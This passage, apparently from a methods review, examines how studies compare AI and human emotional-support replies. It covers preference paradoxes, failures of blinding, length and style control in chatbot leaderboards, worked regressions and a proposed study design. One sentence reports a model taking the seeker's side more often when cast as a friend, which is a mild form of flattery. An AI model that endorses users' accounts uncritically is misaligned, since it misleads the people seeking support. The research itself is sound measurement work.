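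### Choosing a person, rating the AI higher

In all these studies, the researcher decided who would reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose for themselves and were always told the truth about the author. In that paper's first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI", then read and rated a reply from that source.

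In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate an empathetic response, one good and one bad from each of three areas: work, relationships and personal goals. For each situation, they chose a person or an AI to reply. The researchers then randomly picked one situation for which the participant had chosen a person and one for which they had chosen an AI. A different online participant wrote each human reply, and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones. Participants received the replies within about a day.

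| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose a person | AI's lead in empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in feeling heard (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | imagined | five student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined score) | – |
| 2 | 196 | imagined | the same assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | imagined | selected laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
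| 4 | 148 | their own | online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Participants chose a person more often than an AI in every study but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for a person was moderate. In the fourth study, 48% chose a person for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split their choices equally. Some of the AI choices in the first three studies may have come from curiosity, since participants were offered two decks 16 or 20 times and probably wanted to see what was in both.

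The third study used replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, including those by the crisis responders. The AI's lead was much smaller than in the second study, where student assistants had written the human replies. Both studies drew their participants from a university's pool of undergraduates. The situations also changed, with half now happy, but the most likely explanation for the smaller lead is that the human replies were better written.

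The fourth study is the most realistic, but letting participants choose between a person and an AI weakens the comparison. They rated replies from each source only for situations in which they had wanted that source. If they kept their most painful or complicated problems for people, the human writers had the harder task. Anyone who chose the same source all six times received just one reply, so the comparison includes 119 people and leaves out those with the firmest preferences, such as someone who would never confide in a chatbot.

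Because every label was truthful, the study also can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. The AI's lead of 0.26 already includes any loss from the AI label. In Yin and colleagues' study, the AI had almost no lead when its replies were labeled as AI. The results may differ because GPT-4o wrote better replies than Bing Chat, but Wenger and colleagues' participants had also chosen the AI for that situation, which would make them less likely to resent it.

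Participants in all four studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, even though they knew which replies were the AI's. If raters give replies credit for effort, they apparently still do so when they know a machine wrote them. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as though the AI were a person. Perceived effort counted for more in human replies, however. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 more points of empathy for a human reply and 0.59 more for an AI reply.

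People can rate AI replies higher and still choose a human responder. They rate the words after reading them, but they choose a responder beforehand, and that choice may reflect a wish for another person to know what happened. Wenger and colleagues found that the AI had no reliable advantage over high-quality human replies in how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed. People may have had those qualities in mind when they chose a person.

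### Imagined problems and practical suggestions

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies that researchers at Manchester and Durham published in *Emotion* in July. The studies had 1,233 participants and compared messages by people with messages by ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without telling participants who had written which. The messages responded to set scenarios, such as losing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house, so participants were judging support for imagined problems. Some of the questions, however, were about their own emotions.

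Participants found the models' messages more supportive than the human ones in scenarios about anger and fear, and the models' messages left them feeling more positive. For sadness, the two worked equally well. This limit on the usual finding is useful because many people associate emotional support with sadness.

The researchers then tested two possible explanations by changing the messages. Adding or removing validation, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", made no difference to how helpful the messages seemed. Specific, practical suggestions, such as a breathing technique, a next step or a step-by-step way to rethink the situation, made the messages seem more helpful and improved how participants felt, whether a person or a model had written them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the work with four studies, identifies these suggestions as a key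 reason for the models' advantage.

This fits poorly with the theory that models score well because they validate so reliably. It also seems to contradict a follow-up study in which Yin and colleagues had third-party raters examine the replies. Yin and colleagues found that the AI gave more emotional support than people did and avoided excessive practical suggestions, which they argue may do little to make someone feel heard.

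Both findings may be right, because the studies measured different outcomes. A suggestion can improve someone's mood without making them feel understood. The kind of suggestion also matters. According to Belén López-Pérez, one of the Manchester researchers, a person might typically propose a walk or a cup of tea, while a chatbot goes through a technique step by step.

Participants may also overrate advice when they only imagine the problem. Someone who imagines losing a promotion hasn't already spoken to their manager or tried a breathing exercise, so almost any sensible suggestion is new to them. Real recipients may have tried the suggestions already, as one user of Quan and colleagues' companion repeatedly found. The experiment shows that specific suggestions can help, but real recipients would probably find more of them useless than the participants did.

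### What blinding can and can't answer

A blind comparison measures whose words people prefer, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know how well a model writes or which features of a reply people like. A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot has more use for a comparison with truthful labels, which measures how people respond to support when they know its source. The service can't use a blind result as its forecast of how users will respond, because they will know what they are talking to.

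In the first relationship-advice experiment, a third group was not told who wrote the advice. They rated their satisfaction with GPT-4's advice 4.08, close to the 4.13 it received when labelled as human and further from the 3.91 it received when labelled as AI. These readers seem to have assumed that a person wrote the unlabelled text, at least when it sounded like a person's. A blind test may therefore give an AI's reply a higher rating than it would get in ordinary use, where people know it comes from an AI.

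Readers who recognise AI writing change the result in a different way. Suppose the AI's text is worth 0.6 points and belief in an AI author costs 0.7, as in the estimates from Yin and colleagues' study. The gap a researcher will observe is then:

observed gap = 0.6 − 0.7 × (share who think the AI's reply is AI-written − share who think the human reply is AI-written)

If 50% of raters suspect each reply of coming from an AI, the effects cancel out and the gap is the full 0.6. If 70% recognise the AI's reply and 30% wrongly suspect the human one, the gap falls to 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.32. If everyone guesses correctly, it is −0.1, the same as with truthful labels. A study described as blind can therefore give any result between −0.1 and 0.6, depending on how recognisable the writing is.

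People's ability to recognise AI-written replies seems to vary a great deal. Howe and colleagues' participants couldn't tell GPT-4 from newspaper columnists, while the evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* identified almost every chatbot answer. In the Manchester and Durham studies, many participants guessed the source correctly. The University of Manchester reports that guessing correctly didn't reduce the benefit in the studies where the models' messages had scored higher. Perhaps a private guess has less effect than an explicit label, or perhaps the source of sympathy matters less when the problem isn't your own.

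The calculation also assumes that people mark a reply down when they think an AI wrote it, and not everyone does. In Ruben and colleagues' study, people rated the chatbot's replies higher when they believed a chatbot had written them. With raters like these, failed blinding would exaggerate the AI's lead.

Asking raters afterwards who they think wrote each reply shows whether the blinding failed, but not how that affected the ratings. A rater may dislike a reply because it seems to come from an AI, or may decide it came from an AI because it did not move them. Either would produce the same correlation between guesses and scores.

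## Ways to reduce the biases

Most remedies reduce one bias but introduce some other distortion. If every reply must be about 100 words, for example, researchers can't learn that one writer would have stopped at 20. The most useful remedies come before rating begins, because statistics can correct only some design faults.

### Before anyone rates a reply

Bias from unequal instructions is the easiest to prevent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. Wenger and colleagues did so when they asked student assistants and GPT-4o for replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues instead had freelancers write as a close friend of the seeker and models write as a peer supporter. A role can change what a supporter writes. In *What Users Cannot See*, GPT-5.6 took the seeker's side more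 often as a friend than as a therapist.

It is better to give people enough time to write their replies, and record how much they use, than to give them the same time as a model, which needs only seconds. Gueorguieva and colleagues' freelancers wrote 10 to 17 replies in one and a half to two hours, or roughly 5 to 12 minutes per reply. Muthukumar's health professionals spent less than two minutes per reply.

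Giving a word range in the instructions isn't enough, because models may not follow it. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' second study, the limit was 150 words, but GPT-4o averaged 179 and Llama 3.3 averaged 168. Researchers should count the words and request a new reply when one falls outside the range. They should also remove formatting. One of GPT-4 Turbo's published replies has six numbered suggestions with bold headings, which make the reply look thorough and suggest that a model wrote it.

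The human writers may secretly use a model. Gueorguieva and colleagues discarded a few replies with obvious signs of copying but couldn't rule out copying in the rest. Undetected copying makes the human replies more like the model's and so hides part of any difference between them. Disabling paste helps, though writers can still retype a chatbot's answer.

**Matching lengths.** People tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain, according to a review of early healthcare studies cited in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Matching the average lengths of human and model replies does not solve this, because the replies in a pair can still differ greatly in length. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' second study, the Redditors' replies averaged 183 words and GPT-4o's averaged 179, but the standard deviations were 99 and 8.

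The researcher can match lengths pair by pair by generating several model replies to each message and taking the first whose length is within, say, 10% of the human reply's. Taking the first reply rather than the best avoids favouring the model. Trimming a long model reply to fit would favour the human, since the cut might remove the reply's main point.

Matching replies by length has limits even when researchers do it well. Howe and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both found that models kept their lead when replies were similar in length, which is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain the lead. But neither result shows how people would react to the longer replies that chatbots write without a length limit. Matching also can't measure how much difference length makes, which requires comparing padded and shortened versions of the same reply, as in the example of the three job rejections.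 Researchers should edit both human and model replies, and someone who hasn't seen the ratings should check that the padding adds no support. Edited text can read awkwardly, so researchers should use several different replies for each version.

**Choosing human baselines.** Adding a second human baseline shows how much the result depends on who wrote the human replies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This baseline is reasonable for testing the claim that a model writes better than most people, but testing a claim about counsellors requires replies written by counsellors.

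The number of writers matters as much as their type. Suppose writers' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average of k writers then has a standard error of 0.3/√k, which gives a margin of error of about 0.26 points for five writers and 0.08 for fifty. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had only five writers in each human group. In their fourth study, Wenger and colleagues had a different person write each human reply. This largely solves the problem but requires recruiting over a hundred writers.

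*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Emotional-support comparisons would be easier to interpret if they reported the same details.

Studies can add a person working with a model as another baseline. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compares explanations of end-of-life care written by doctors, by an AI, and by doctors revising the AI's drafts. Thirty health professionals rated the explanations for empathy. An estimated 85% of ratings for the revised drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 43% for the doctors alone and 42% for the AI alone. Without the revised drafts, the study would have found doctors and the AI about equal and missed the highest-rated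 option.

### Adjusting for length afterwards

When replies already differ in length, researchers can include length as a covariate, which means adding it to the equation that predicts the rating:

rating = a + b × (1 if a model wrote the reply, 0 if a person did) + c × words

Here, b estimates the language model's lead when replies are equally long. Bergner and colleagues adjusted for length this way, and none of their main results changed. Length did not significantly predict any of the outcomes.

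This is evidence against a simple length effect, but it has two weaknesses. The 54 replies were typical in length for each kind of writer, so there were probably few long human replies or short model replies to compare. When lengths barely overlap, the adjustment relies on extrapolation. Adjusting for length also doesn't remove the difference in comprehensiveness. Across all 3,652 replies, the models offered an average of 5.6 ways of coping and the human writers 1.3.

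Pairwise choices need a different equation. The best-known one comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

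P(model preferred) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The first term stands for the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the third allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is:

length = φ × tanh((words in model's answer − words in baseline's answer) / s)

In this term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and four as almost exactly 1. Length can be measured in words or any other consistent unit. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

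"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its adjustment for answer length by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the adjustment, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

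Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging two win rates, one for pairs in which the model's reply was longer and one for pairs in which it was shorter. This method is easier to explain, but it needs many pairs of each kind. When a model is compared with people, its reply may be longer in nearly every pair, which leaves almost no pairs for the second win rate.

Length control can also reward bad short answers. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. These answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7%, but without a safeguard their length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to length. A penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident with human supporters. If a hurried doctor writes two careless lines, the adjustment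 may attribute the poor result to brevity and score the doctor as if they had written a longer reply.

**From length control to style control.** AlpacaEval's models are now obsolete, but later leaderboards use the same idea. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the site's chatbots. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that ran the site, published the method in August 2024. The length feature is relative:

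length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. This suits supportive replies, where adding a second sentence matters more than adding a twentieth. The other three features count headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. When all four were controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

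Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard from September 2025 that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Speed matters in live support too, since a person could hardly write a thoughtful paragraph in two seconds. LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, adds a 95% confidence interval to each rating, which helps readers avoid treating a tiny gap as a real difference.

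These adjustments are imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. The paper recommends putting a length limit in the instruction so that the expected length is clear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis is observational and that longer answers may really be better. They suggest randomised trials of length, which is the same approach as testing padded and shortened replies.

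### A worked adjustment

Suppose 200 raters each see a different pair of replies, one from a person and one from a model, and choose the better one. In every pair, the model's reply is at least as long as the person's.

| Lengths in the pair | Pairs | Model preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Model's reply longer | 160 | 118 | 74% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |

A simple version of length control uses a variable called "longer", which is 1 when the model's reply is longer and 0 when the lengths match:

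logit(p) = a + b × longer

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. For the matched pairs, a = ln(22/18) = 0.20. For the others, a + b = ln(118/42) = 1.03, so b = 0.83. Setting "longer" to 0 gives the length-controlled rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.20)) = 0.55

The model's win rate therefore falls from 70% to 55%. With only two categories, the regression gives the same result as the 40 matched pairs alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so either the model or the human writers could be well ahead. A regression on exact word counts would use all 200 pairs and give a narrower interval, but it would have to assume a particular relation between length and preference.

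The 55% would also be misleading if the longer replies contained more support. Suppose the model's extra words are padding in 80 of the 160 pairs and a useful question or suggestion in the other 80. The table shows two ways the model could have won 118 of the 160.

| Extra words | Pairs | Wins if raters reward length | Wins if raters reward support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 80 | 59 (74%) | 44 (55%) |
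| Useful question or suggestion | 80 | 59 (74%) | 74 (93%) |
| Total | 160 | 118 | 118 |

In the first case, padding raises the model's win rate as much as a useful question does, so raters are rewarding length and the correction to 55% is justified. In the second, padding leaves the win rate the same as in the matched pairs, so raters are rewarding the added support. The adjustment still gives 55%, which wrongly removes the advantage the model gained from that support.

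Someone can separate the two cases by coding which replies contain added support, without seeing the raters' choices. The equation then needs one more term:

logit(p) = a + b × longer + c × added support

If raters reward length, b is 0.83 and c is 0. If they reward support, b is 0 and c is ln(74/6) − 0.20 = 2.31. When the researcher then sets "longer" to 0 but leaves the added support in place, the adjusted win rate is 55% in the first case and 70% in the second.

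Real replies rarely divide so neatly. Even in the matched pairs, a person who writes as much as a model has probably tried harder than most, so the 55% may come from comparing the model with the most committed human writers. Randomly assigning word ranges avoids this problem, which no adjustment of existing replies can fully solve.

### Asking better questions

Separate questions about comfort and advice show what a model's lead consists of. Bergner and colleagues' participants rated three qualities on seven-point scales.

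| Quality | GPT-4o | Mental health professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 4.95 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Emotional validation | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Action orientation | 5.22 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

GPT-4o outscored the professionals by 0.72 points for taking the recipient's perspective and by 1.61 for helping them act. Avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser, made up 75% of the laypeople's suggestions and 35% of the models'. Someone who thinks blocking is the best answer to an anonymous insult might therefore prefer the laypeople's advice, even though it scores lower for helping the recipient act. Asking whether the recipient wanted advice at all would help.

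Researchers should report each score separately, because adding them together would again favor comprehensive replies. They could also have different raters answer different questions, since a rater who likes a reply's warmth may also score its advice generously.

Raters who look for specific behaviours, such as endorsing the seeker's account, can record separately whether each is present and how strong it is, as in *What Users Cannot See*. This distinguishes a rater who missed the behaviour from one who noticed it but thought it mild. It also gives an easily understood result, such as the share of replies that take sides. But a checklist covers only what its designers thought of, so a reply can avoid every listed fault and still be unhelpful.

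Trained raters can apply such a checklist more consistently than lay raters, but their training also influences their judgments. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, one therapist praised a chatbot for reflecting the client's feelings and said their own training had taught them to do the same. A therapist from a different school of therapy might have been less impressed. Using raters from two or more professional backgrounds would make the result less dependent on one school, though the raters would probably agree less.

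To check the blinding, researchers should ask raters who they think wrote each reply, but only after all the ratings are in, because raters who expect the question may start looking for clues. The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says* reports that the 830 participants in *When ELIZA meets therapists* guessed only slightly better than chance. According to Healio (2025), they still responded more positively to replies they thought a therapist had written.

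Researchers can give a random part of the sample explicit labels saying who wrote each reply, some true and some false. The difference in ratings between replies labelled as human and those labelled as model-written shows how much a belief about the author affects the rating. Researchers can use it to estimate how far correct guesses about authorship could have changed the blind result. This is better than leaving out the raters who guessed correctly, which would create a new bias because the remaining model replies would be those that had passed for human, probably among the model's best. False labels deceive participants, so they need an explanation afterwards.

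### Conversations, recipients and later outcomes

Having raters judge whole conversations reduces the bias towards replies that try to do everything at once. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, 19 human and 16 AI therapists treated the same three AI-generated clients, and raters judged the transcripts blind. Using the same clients makes the conversations easier to compare, but simulated clients can't show whether the therapy would make a person feel better.

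Reading time is one of the main drawbacks of rating whole sessions. The 103 sessions contain 233,691 words, an average of about 2,270 each. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs about an hour and a half to read ten sessions, compared with six minutes for ten replies of 150 words.

LLM judges can do much of that reading if people check their work. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), an LLM made 10,000 pairwise choices between conversations for each of five scenarios. Human raters then chose between conversations too, so that the researchers could test whether people preferred the same ones. The analysis accounted for several choices coming from the same person, because treating 20 choices by one rater as choices by 20 people would make the result look more certain than it is.

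Live conversations take even more resources to study. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people talk to an AI counsellor in virtual reality. Each person tried four versions, which varied in how attentively the counsellor spoke and whether it copied the participant's expressions and posture. Attentive language reliably raised perceived empathy, but copying had only a marginal effect on how human the counsellor seemed. When 20 people each try both versions being compared, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.65 standard deviations or larger, and many real effects in this field are smaller.

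Recipients can judge whether a reply fits their situation, but each one has to describe a problem, wait for a reply and come back. In Wenger and colleagues' fourth study, 140 of 148 participants returned, although the researchers had planned for 25% to drop out. The return rate was probably high because the second part opened about eight hours after the first. Researchers who use a longer wait should expect to lose more people, and those who drop out may be the ones doing worst.

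The most serious gap is that a well-liked reply may not help the recipient, and studies can address it by following recipients for weeks. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compares empathetic, non-empathetic and standard versions of a long-term exercise coach, so that differences in behaviour can be traced to the empathetic language. Its pilot, meant partly to check that the system worked, had nine, eight and four participants in the three groups. Comparing nine people with eight would reliably detect only a very large effect, around 1.5 standard deviations.

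The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

After a month, the breakup chatbot's advantage over its control group was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 250 people in each group. The difference between a model and a competent human supporter may be much smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

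### A protocol that combines the remedies

A university group could combine most of these remedies in one study. The researchers would first test whether people with ordinary problems prefer a model's reply to a trained supporter's when both replies are the same length and written under the same instructions. They would then test whether these people feel better after talking to the model or to the supporter.

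The researchers recruit 280 adults, each of whom describes a current problem. They exclude anyone who mentions self-harm or needs clinical care and direct them to help. Each remaining participant receives three replies: one from a layperson, one from a trained supporter with experience of text counselling, and one from a current language model. All the writers follow the same instructions and write 90 to 110 words, and the human writers have ten minutes per reply. The researchers use the model's first reply that falls within the word range and remove all formatting.

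The seekers know that some replies may come from an AI, but not which ones. They read the three replies in random order and rate each separately on how understood it makes them feel, how comforting it is and how useful its advice is. They then rank the replies, and guess who wrote each one only after that. The main result is the share of seekers who rank the model's reply above the trained supporter's, and the comparison with laypeople is secondary.

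The sample size depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. The pooled effect of 0.54 from earlier studies corresponds to a win rate of 65%. Equal length and better human writers will probably reduce it, so the researchers plan for 60%. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from an even split, they need:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194 choices

This assumes that all the choices are independent, but some will concern the same writer. If each supporter writes four replies and the results for one writer's replies correlate at 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the number by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, which gives 252. Allowing for a 10% loss of participants raises it to 280. The study therefore needs 70 laypeople and 70 trained supporters, each writing four replies.

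The same seekers then each have a live 15-minute text chat. The researchers randomly assign half to the model and half to a trained supporter, and truthfully tell seekers which one they have. Each supporter holds two conversations. Seekers rate their distress just before the chat, just after it and a week later. This part compares the two kinds of support as people would normally receive them, knowing which one they are talking to.

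| Part | People | Main measure | Smallest effect it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ranking | 280 seekers, 70 laypeople, 70 trained supporters | share who rank the model above the trained supporter | 60% against 50% |
| Live conversation | the same seekers and trained supporters | distress after the chat and a week later | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Length experiment | 200 third-party raters | ratings of original, padded and fuller replies | 0.2 standard deviations |
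| Coding | three trained raters | behaviours present in 300 replies, and their strength | none set in advance |

For the length experiment, the researchers take human and model replies to 30 of the problems, with the seekers' permission, and write a padded and a fuller version of each. Every third-party rater reads four original, four padded and four fuller replies, and never sees two versions of the same reply. When each person rates every condition, the study needs about 7.85 / d² raters, where d is the effect size, or 196 for an effect of 0.2. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used a similar calculation to choose 54 raters for an effect of 0.4. The three trained raters code all the replies to 100 randomly chosen problems, which takes each of them ten hours at two minutes a reply.

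Wenger and colleagues paid online participants $12 an hour, and Gueorguieva and colleagues' freelancers charged up to $30. At those rates, with about 45 minutes from each seeker, payments would total a modest sum of roughly $7,300, excluding platform fees and the researchers' own time. Scheduling 140 live conversations would probably be harder than paying for them.

If the true preference were 55%, as in the worked adjustment, the study would probably miss it. Detecting it would take about 780 independent choices, or just over 1,000 after allowing for shared writers. The conversations would also need twice as many seekers to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Because they have no control group, they can't show how much of any improvement would have happened anyway. A group with less money could leave out the length experiment, because the narrow word range already protects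 the main result, but it should keep both human baselines.
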